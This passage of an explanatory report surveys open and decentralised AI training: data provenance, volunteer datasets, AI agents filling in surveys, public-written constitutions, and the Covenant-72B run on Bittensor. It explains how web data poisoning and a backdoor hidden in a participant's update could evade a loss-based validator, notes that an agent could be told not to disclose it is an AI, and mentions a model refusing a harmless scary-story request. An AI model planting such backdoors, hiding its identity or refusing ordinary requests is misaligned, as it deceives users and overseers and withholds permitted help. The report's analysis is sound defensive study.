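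**Provenance records** show where each document came from and when. Developers could use them to give less weight to pages with open comment forms, as Graf and colleagues suggest, or to treat text that appears between two crawls as riskier. If a source is later exposed as malicious, developers can use the records before training the next model to find everything that source supplied. The records don't show whether a document is true. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only material that appears on many websites, but the Pravda network can defeat that rule because its 150 seemingly independent sites repeat the same sources. This amounts to a Sybil attack on any method that counts websites.

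Curated corpora contain only chosen sources, including volunteer projects with their own moderators. They offer the most protection but the least variety. Small languages would lose the most. For example, excluding government-controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of all Uyghur web text.

All three methods require someone to decide whose writing counts, usually the developer, using rules that outsiders cannot see. Open projects publish their filters, so anyone can check them for bias, but attackers can also test their text against them. Graf and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

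Some defences do not change the dataset. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether training a model to drop known backdoors can also remove unknown ones. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does, by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. These checks could stop the attacker's program from running even if nobody found the poisoned pages, but they would not stop a chatbot from repeating a false story it had learned.

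## Training material written by volunteers and the public

A model trained on web text can continue a passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so with a much smaller set of example conversations and judgements about which of several answers is best. Companies usually pay people to produce this material, and they keep it private. A few projects have instead asked volunteers or members of the public, who, unlike people who write web pages, know they are helping to train a model.

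### How OpenAssistant worked

OpenAssistant began in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, as an attempt to build an open alternative to it. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The volunteers built branching conversations, which the project called conversation trees.

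1. A volunteer wrote an opening request. This task was so popular that a lottery decided which requests to continue.
2. Other volunteers checked the request for spam and rated its quality. Under the settings listed in the paper, each message needed three reviews.
3. Volunteers playing the assistant wrote competing replies, and others wrote follow-up questions to those replies. Any path from the opening request to a later message is a usable conversation.
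4. More volunteers ranked the competing replies from best to worst.

Of the 66,497 trees, only 10,968 were complete when the project released the data, and 52,159 consisted of a single opening request. Volunteers could think of a question in a minute, but a good answer often took research, so they produced far more questions than they could answer. The project gave extra points for writing replies, but the imbalance remained.

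Volunteers often ranked the same replies differently. To merge their rankings, the project used a voting method called ranked pairs, which counts how many people preferred each reply to each of the others. It accepts these results from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Suppose nine people rank three replies. Four choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. Seven people then prefer B to C, six prefer A to B, and five prefer C to A. The method accepts the first two results, which give the order A, B, C, and skips the third because it contradicts them. In practice a reply needed only three rankings, so two volunteers who agreed could settle the order.

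The system automatically removed messages that received several spam flags, and moderators reviewed messages that volunteers had marked as hateful, sexual or revealing personal details. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", a list of the users who had drawn the most complaints. As a check, Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over about 75,000 messages. Deleted messages scored more than three times as high for obscenity as those that remained, and nearly eight times as high for sexual content. Even the deleted messages had low scores on average, partly because moderators also removed messages for errors of fact or grammar.

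### Who wrote the conversations, and what they achieved

The project had many volunteers, but they were less varied than one might expect. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The project recruited these respondents through its chat server, so they were probably more active than most volunteers. English and Spanish dominated the dataset. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) reports that about 41% of the user-role messages were in English. Spanish was common largely because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had publicised the project.

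A small number of very active users wrote a significant share of the material. Kilcher and colleagues warn that these users' values and interests are probably over-represented. The points and leaderboards may have made this worse by rewarding people for contributing more.

Training on the data produced working assistants. The average score of Falcon, an open model with 40 billion parameters, rose from 72.3 to 74.0 on a group of standard language tests after training on the best-ranked conversations. Kilcher and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent, although their smallest model, Pythia, scored 60.3 both before and after. One OpenAssistant model beat ChatGPT in a contest judged by another language model, but none came close on programming, where ChatGPT scored 0.72 and the best OpenAssistant model scored 0.20.

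Training on the volunteers' rankings helped less than training on OpenAI's own rankings had helped its models. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the reason is that the volunteers ranked replies written by people. OpenAI had collected rankings of its own model's replies, which reveal that model's particular faults.

The project closed in October 2023. According to Willison (2023), its founder Yannic Kilcher announced that other teams were already using the dataset, but that running the servers and moderation teams had become too much work to justify. Some supporters were angry, and JuliaBonita blamed poor leadership and communication in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page. Someone who appears to have been a founder replied that the whole founding team had other jobs and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over.

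Although thousands of people could write messages, the project depended on a handful of organisers to keep it running, as much as a company's product depends on the company. But the volunteers' data, code and models were already public under open licences, so other teams could keep using them after the organisers left.

### More languages, fewer writers in each

Aya, a project led by the AI company Cohere, aimed to cover languages that OpenAssistant had mostly missed. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how 2,997 people in 119 countries wrote or edited 204,114 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages. Only about 2% of the pairs are in English, and Malagasy has the most, with 14,597.

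But many languages had very few contributors. The median was 15 per language, and in 12 languages five or fewer people wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi had one contributor each. Aya relied on speakers of the same language to review one another's work, which is hard to do with so few people. One contributor misunderstood the format and submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic that mostly lacked a proper request. A mistake like that would have mattered much less in a language with a hundred writers.

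The volunteers' own pairs also make up only 0.04% of the wider Aya Collection that Cohere eventually released. Nearly all of its 513 million items were adapted or machine-translated from existing datasets. Volunteers influenced these items indirectly, by writing templates in 74 languages for turning existing datasets into requests and answers, according to *Aya Model* (2024).

### When the crowd asks a machine

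OpenAssistant banned volunteers who pasted in ChatGPT's answers and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some of these answers will have gone undetected. Paid workers have a stronger reason to cheat than volunteers, since finishing faster earns them more.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made the first well-known estimate of how many online workers use language models for their tasks. They repeated an older summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognises AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Language models summarise well, so the rate may be lower for other tasks.

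Later figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues report that AI-assisted submissions are uncommon but routinely approved. These findings are compatible, because many people may have used AI at some point even if few of the answers submitted on a given day involve it. Sehgal and colleagues make a similar distinction about their own survey of 2,500 people, which asked about any past use, permitted or not.

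Researchers also disagree about the danger posed by programs that complete whole surveys by themselves. The political scientist Sean Westwood built one in 2025. In his abstract, reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the danger. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

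Some evidence suggests that surveys can detect AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), an agent running on Claude sometimes used the optional comment box to say that an AI had filled in the survey. Neither the check nor this kind of disclosure is a lasting defence, because agents keep improving and a dishonest user could tell one not to reveal itself.

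Some accounts that look like bots are run by people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a trade in Mechanical Turk worker accounts among people who often live in a different country than they claim. Anyone who buys a second account can answer twice, which is a small Sybil attack. An outside researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* also considers the problem broader than chatbots and includes coordinated human fraud in it.

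Borrowed answers matter because they cause correlated errors. Suppose 1,000 people label a sentence as true or false, and each has a 70% chance of being right. On average, 700 will be right, and the majority answer is almost certain to be correct. Now suppose 340 of them copy the same model's answer, and the model is wrong. Of the other 660, about 462 will be right and 198 wrong. The wrong answer then wins by about 538 to 462, even though two thirds of the crowd answered independently.

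The loss of variety is harder to notice in free text, because no answer is plainly wrong. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, the source of the 34% figure, compared AI-written answers with human answers written before ChatGPT existed. The AI's answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. A developer who collected them to study people's opinions would underestimate how much people disagree.

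Detecting AI use in surveys may require looking at more than one of a person's answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* found that patterns across the full set can reveal it.

### Letting the public write the rules

Members of the public can also write the rules a model should follow, while software generates the examples. Anthropic's method for this, Constitutional AI, starts from a list of principles called a constitution. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The model learns which responses to prefer by training on many such choices.

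Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested whether the public could supply the principles. One of the project's leaders was Divya Siddarth, lead author of *How AI Fails Us*. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, though not race. They also had to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month, because pilot studies without this filter attracted spam. The researchers assumed that the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than recently discussing AI, so the sample probably left out many people with little interest in AI.

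Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals they could not implement through training, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

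**Measuring agreement.** Software sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. The researchers then scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

If 90% of each group agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 99% of the larger group agree but only 50% of the smaller one do, the score is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The larger group had about 65% of the voters, so overall support in the second case would be 82%, but the statement would still fail because the cut-off was 0.723.

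A minority large enough to form its own group can block a statement but can't get one adopted that the majority rejects, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only half right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. The strength of this veto also depends on how many groups the software finds. With five groups that each agreed 90% of the time, the score would be 0.59, and the statement would fail despite being popular in every group.

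**Writing the constitution.** The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.723 only because it gave 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, so that the two would be comparable. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the AI judge, ending up with 75 principles.

Requiring agreement across groups removed most of the hard questions. A statement that put the common good above individual rights failed, as did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the constitution takes no position on which matters more. Many of its principles concern honesty, fairness and kindness, which few people oppose. Merging similar statements also gave an idea that many people had submitted no more weight than an unusual one. "Choose the response that is least scary" became a principle, and the finished model refused a request for a very scary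 story.

### What the public's rules changed

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. To test the effect of these differences, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
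|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The bias test asks questions that don't contain enough information to answer, and records whether the model relies on a stereotype. Bias about disability fell by a comparatively large amount, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. People also rated how harmful the models were, and the scores differed by 22 points, which was barely significant. The paper calls this scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

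On questions from opinion polls, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model had learned to be impartial and so declined more often to give an opinion. Participants had asked for a neutral assistant, not one that shared their views, so this result may be what they wanted.

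The experiment shows that training a model on principles written by the public need not make it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model follows those principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle. The experiment also compared only one pair of models.

### OpenAI's version

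OpenAI's Model Spec, a document similar to a constitution, describes how the company's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge example responses rather than write rules. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

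The participants' rankings agreed with the reasoning model's about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure of 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that the reasoning model had already learned from human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' regardless of what the Model Spec said.

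OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed. However, no researcher could read the responses of a much larger group.

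OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included revisions to the guidelines on political content. Other changes clarified existing wording without altering the principle behind it. Proposals were less likely to succeed if they concerned rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority.

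OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping a veto. Participants judged each response in isolation, so they might approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety, or of political messages without considering the effect of producing millions of them. But OpenAI could have explained these risks to participants and let them deliberate before ranking anything. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in this kind of public feedback, so later rounds may include those steps.

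### Who could overrule the crowd

| Project | Who could take part | Who combined the contributions | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Anyone who signed up | Software, with settings chosen by the organisers | Moderators, who could delete everything a user had written |
| Aya | Anyone fluent in a supported language | The project team, which left out languages with fewer than 50 contributions | Other contributors, by editing, and the project team |
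| Collective Constitutional AI | American adults who passed the researchers' screening | Researchers, who merged and reworded statements | The same researchers, by removing statements before the vote count |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | People OpenAI recruited who could read English | A researcher and a reasoning model | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

All four projects published their data, which gives outsiders some power to check the organisers. A critic of Collective Constitutional AI could apply a different cut-off, or count repeated ideas more heavily, and see which principles changed. Training a model on the revised principles would still take a developer with enough computing power and a reason to do it.

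The participants themselves had no such check. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers likewise used their reworded rules in training without first checking them with participants. A second vote on the finished wording would have taken little work compared with the rest of the project and shown whether people still agreed with their own rules after someone else had edited them.

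## Covenant-72B: an open training run over the internet

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained on computers supplied by strangers over the internet. A startup called Covenant AI chose the training text. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and a blockchain network called Bittensor paid participants in its own cryptocurrency. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as the largest of its kind. The arrangement was roughly the reverse of OpenAssistant's, in which volunteers wrote the training material and a few organisers ran the computers.

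### Why training normally needs fast links

In ordinary training, the copies of a model exchange updates after every step. Dedicated cables make this quick inside a data centre, but home connections are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each parameter's change takes up 32 bits, and every computer has to both send and receive the changes. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take

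2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

That is about eight days. DeepSeek-V3 needed roughly 235,000 steps, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years.

One remedy is to exchange updates less often, as federated averaging already did on phones. In 2023, the DiLoCo method applied this idea to language models, and its developers found that each computer could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But the copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and the loss grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. It roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as a centralised one to produce an equally good model.

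The other remedy is to send less data each time, by rounding the numbers or leaving out the smallest changes. Covenant AI combined both remedies in a method called SparseLoCo.

### One round of training

Each round of the Covenant run had four steps.

1. Every participant started from the same model and trained it for 20 minutes on an assigned share of the text. This was enough for 30 training steps, covering about 12 million tokens.
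2. The participant's software compressed the resulting update and uploaded it to cloud storage.
3. A validator, a computer that scores contributions, selected up to 20 of the updates.
4. Every participant downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the average. All the copies were then identical again.

The software compressed the changes in blocks of 4,096 parameters, keeping only the 64 largest changes in each block. It used 2 bits for the rounded value of each change and 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a reduction of just over 146 times.

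The software saved the changes it did not send, shrank them by 5% and added them to the next round's changes. Small increases to the same parameter could therefore add up over several rounds until they were large enough to send.

With 20 participants, communication took about 70 seconds per round, so the processors were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for Prime Intellect's earlier run, INTELLECT-1, was 82.1%. Its computers spent 8.3 minutes synchronising after every 38 minutes of training, although its model was only a seventh as large.

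Lidin and colleagues say that participants used at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but these speeds don't fit their other figures. Even after compression, an update to a model this size is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take nearly two and a half minutes, and downloading 19 other updates at 500 would take about ten minutes. The timings would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, but participants would then have needed much faster connections than most homes have.

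### How Gauntlet judges strangers' work

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). By December 2025 its currency, TAO, had a market value of $2.7 billion. The network consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work. Miners do the work, validators score it, and the subnet's owner sets the rules. Covenant AI owned Subnet 3.

Paying strangers gives them a reason to cheat, so Covenant AI used Gauntlet, a scoring system that its team had developed with Steeves. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

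**Measuring usefulness.** The validator tests whether an update makes the model better at predicting text. If θ is the current model, Δ a participant's update, b a small scaling factor and D a random sample of the training text, then

score = loss(θ, D) − loss(θ + bΔ, D)

If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.497 after it, the score is 0.003. A harmful update raises the loss and gets a negative score. Scores vary widely between rounds, and the validator has time to test only a few participants in each. It therefore ranks the participants it has tested and enters the rankings into a rating system like those used in online games.

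Every participant can see the others' updates, so one could submit a copy of somebody else's. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own share of the text. Training on a passage makes a model better at predicting that passage in particular, so an honest update should help more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. A copied update should have no such advantage. The validator keeps a running tally of these comparisons and multiplies it by the participant's rating, so a copier's final score stays near zero. The same test catches someone who submits one update under several names, because each name is assigned different text.

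The payment formula provides some further protection against Sybil attacks. In the 2025 version, rewards rose with the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score. Someone with ten processors could therefore expect to earn more by running one strong participant than ten weak ones.

Covenant AI scaled each update relative to the median size so that no participant could dominate the average by submitting a very large one. The validator also runs quick checks for late uploads, wrong formats and outdated copies of the model. In the 2025 version, each failed check cut the participant's tally by a quarter.

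These measures deal with freeloaders, faulty computers and crude sabotage. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round of the Covenant run, and Gauntlet used updates from 16.9 of them. However, the published tests of Gauntlet do not cover all of these threats. In simulations, Gauntlet correctly gave a higher rating to a participant that trained on twice as much text and a lower rating to one that had fallen three rounds behind.

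### What a loss score can miss

A subtle backdoor would be much harder to detect. An attacker could train on the assigned text but mix in some examples that teach the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears. The update would still be of normal size and lower the loss, most of all on the assigned text, so the validator would detect nothing wrong unless its sample happened to contain the phrase.

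Gauntlet cannot simply forbid extra examples, because it deliberately lets participants use more data or better methods than the standard training script uses. Lidin and colleagues hoped competition would encourage such improvements. They acknowledge that malicious participants may escape detection, but neither of their papers tests a backdoor.

The size limit would still rule out model replacement, which needs a very large update. Averaging would dilute the backdoor, and the attacker would have to keep earning good scores with expensive hardware. But Wang and colleagues' attacks succeeded with small updates, and a long run with paid participants gives a patient attacker many chances.

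Robust aggregation might suit this kind of project better than it suits hospitals. Covenant's participants trained on shares of one text collection, so updates from honest participants should resemble one another and outliers should be more suspicious. The updates are also visible, so investigators could trace a bad one to an account, though not necessarily to a person.

### How good the model was

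Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in data centres. The MMLU benchmark tests general knowledge, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Participants | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved only, over the internet | 32.7% | 70.3% |
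| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved only, over the internet | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open to anyone, over the internet | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One data-centre operator | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One data-centre operator | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B came close to LLaMA-2-70B after training on little more than half as much text. That is good evidence that infrequent, heavily compressed updates from strangers can produce a sound model. Covenant-72B also did far better than INTELLECT-1, but it has seven times as many parameters, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the training method.

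Covenant-72B's lead over LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU is less impressive than it looks. The model scored 62.5% before a short final phase, in which participants trained it on a carefully chosen mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. This added 4.6 points on MMLU but slightly lowered four of the other six scores. LLaMA-2-70B still did better on five of the seven tests.

The baselines are also old, as Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B solved 26.3% of MATH, a set of school competition problems, while leading companies' models are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

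A fairer test of the method would be to train the same model on the same text in a data centre. The nearest equivalent is a 2025 experiment by Lidin and colleagues, in which strangers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. That model and a centrally trained one both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, and they were within half a point of each other on two other tests. But the open run may have used more text. The researchers could not measure how much each participant processed, and they estimated that the run used 100 to 200 billion tokens in total, compared with 120 billion for the central run.

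### How open the run was

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues consider 70 a minimum because accounts can change hands. But one party can also own several accounts, so the number of separate parties could be lower.

The run was permissionless, but hardware was the main barrier to joining. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which are made for data centres, so someone with an ordinary home computer could not take part. INTELLECT-1, which had approved its participants in advance, also pooled mostly professional equipment, using up to 112 older H100 processors at 14 locations.

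Covenant AI also kept control of several central functions. It chose the training text, mostly from a public web collection called DCLM, put a prepared copy in online storage, and trained the chatbot version separately. All updates passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, so a failure there could have halted the run. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most money at stake supplied the official copy of the model and the list of participants whose updates counted. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could decentralise these tasks too.

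This arrangement protected the project from some problems, such as participants slipping propaganda into the shared text collection, although they could still train on their own text. Covenant AI mainly decentralised the supply of computing power.

### The distance to the frontier

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For Covenant-72B, this gives

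6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ calculations

That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 needed but, by Epoch AI's estimate, only about a thousandth of what the largest models had used by the end of 2025. The gap in hardware was similar. An average Covenant round used updates from about 135 processors, assuming each participant had eight, while the largest data centres had computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s.

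Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with about five-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that they will continue for that long. It thinks that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, and that gathering enough computers is the harder problem. It looked at two existing networks as a guide to what might be possible.

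- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate how proteins move, reached a peak that could have supported a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days. That is similar to the scale of GPT-4.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same amount spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ calculations, which would have been enough for a frontier model in late 2025.

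Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but would probably not reach the frontier this decade. The upper figure seems optimistic for a network like Bittensor. All the TAO in existence was worth less than a tenth as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment, and the network has to pay participants enough to keep them from renting their processors to someone else.

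The gap has probably widened since Covenant-72B. If the largest runs kept growing five-fold per year, those of late 2026 used about 5,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Large companies have little reason to train over the ordinary internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. Smaller runs could still matter, partly because they may escape rules that apply only to large data centres.

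### Who holds power on Bittensor

Bittensor has to combine scores from validators who may be dishonest. If every account counted equally, one person could gain influence by creating many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. The network therefore weights validators by stake, the amount of TAO that they and their supporters have committed, which makes influence depend on wealth. It combines the scores with a stake-weighted median, so anyone with more than half the stake can determine the result, as the largest skin centre did in Malkani's simulated hospital network.

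Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how concentrated stake was, using daily records for 121,567 accounts in all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority of the stake.

They also tested whether the network paid for good work or for wealth, using correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80 to 0.95. Among miners, it was 0.50 to 0.80, while the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30.

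The figures on concentration are more convincing than those on performance. Lui and Sun measured a miner's performance by how far validators agreed about it, which doesn't directly measure the quality of the work. The concentration figures count accounts rather than people, and one person can own many accounts, while an exchange can hold stake for thousands of customers. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, which gives them a reason to find fault with Bittensor. Still, the data come from a public ledger, and the pattern is too strong to depend much on how they analysed it.

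Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, which suggests that some of the imbalance fades as a subnet grows. Lui and Sun propose capping how much of any one account's stake counts. The cap would make it harder for a few accounts to take control, but only if rich holders could not evade it by splitting their stake among several accounts.

Their data end just before Bittensor changed its system in February 2025. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how much newly issued TAO each subnet received. Since then, each subnet has had its own token, and its share of new TAO has depended on how investors trade. Ownership of these tokens is still concentrated. In *State of Bittensor*, a May 2026 report from the cryptocurrency broker FalconX, Gaspar found that the top 20 to 50 holders owned most of the supply in many subnets.

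### The break with Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his main accusation, that Steeves still controlled a network he claimed he no longer ran. Three people, known as the Triumvirate, held the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor's software. Dare said this arrangement was "decentralization theatre" because Steeves effectively controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked.

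Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by cutting off its subnets' supply of new tokens, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure, and timing token sales to pressure the company.

Steeves responded the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend the supply of new tokens. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnets because they were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, but said Dare was removing honest criticism. He said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the main accusation, which was about his control of the Triumvirate.

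Both accounts of the token supply can be partly true. Under the rules at the time, a subnet received less new TAO when investors moved money out of it. A large holder could therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special authority. Steeves said that his sales had affected the supply in the same way as anyone else's.

Bittensor's own documents support part of Dare's main accusation. In December 2024, Bittensor's *Governance* page described the Triumvirate, a group of Opentensor Foundation employees, as needing approval from a senate of leading validators. By mid-2026, Bittensor had removed the senate from its software, and the updated page stated that there was no voting on the blockchain. Three keys belonging to the foundation controlled upgrades and other privileged operations. Very few people therefore had formal control of the network, but this does not prove that Steeves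 personally directed the other keyholders or set out to punish Covenant AI.

Gaspar writes that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations, which goes too far, because Steeves denied them without disproving them. Gaspar also owns a company that benefits from interest in Bittensor. But his report shows that Covenant AI's departure harmed people who had no part in the dispute. Covenant AI sold all its subnet tokens, and their prices fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. TAO also dropped from $338 to $285 within two hours, according to The Block.

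### What followed

Steeves proposed making subnet owners lock up their tokens, so that investors would have warning before an owner sold. In July 2026 Bittensor released software that lets ownership of a subnet pass to whoever has the strongest long-term commitment of locked tokens. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, a takeover can happen only if the subnet is more than a year old and the locked commitment reaches 10%.

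Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* argues that most challenges won't be worth attempting. A challenger has to buy a large stake in an established subnet and lock it publicly for two months, which gives the existing owner plenty of time to respond. Even a successful challenge would transfer the subnet to a richer or more patient investor, who may not be better at training models.

Reform of the Triumvirate has been slower. According to Gaspar, Bittensor aims to fully decentralise its governance by the end of 2026. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August, said the new system was not yet running on the main network. It also warned that the planned review stage would add no check on the Triumvirate until the reviewing bodies had members.

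Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 within days of Covenant AI's exit, under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that he promised a 30-billion-parameter model in a month and eventually a trillion-parameter one. Dare still held the subnet's owner key, so Steeves advised people not to buy its token.

Teutonic replaced averaging with a contest. Miners try to improve the current best model, and a new version replaces it if it predicts a set of test passages better by a clear margin. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description published with the first large model, reports 2,163 contests and 203 replacements of the best model between June and August 2026. The best version has 8.6 billion parameters, far fewer than Steeves had promised, but it scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B.

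It is hard to tell how much of that improvement is genuine, because miners chose their own training data and the description does not mention any check for test questions in it. The contest also offers less protection against backdoors than Gauntlet did. A winning model replaces the old one completely, so an attacker's changes are not limited in size or diluted by honest participants' updates. The published model was the 191st champion, and a full record of its training data would require the cooperation of every miner whose version had won before it.

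## Who answers for a model that no single party trained

Every participant in the Covenant-72B run held a complete copy of the model, so any of them could have kept, altered or published it. The startup Pluralis Research wants to train models that nobody holds in full. Each participant's computer stores one slice, and the model works only when participants run their slices together. It is unclear who could fix such a model or turn it off if it turned out to be dangerous, or whom the law would hold responsible.

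### A model cut into seven slices

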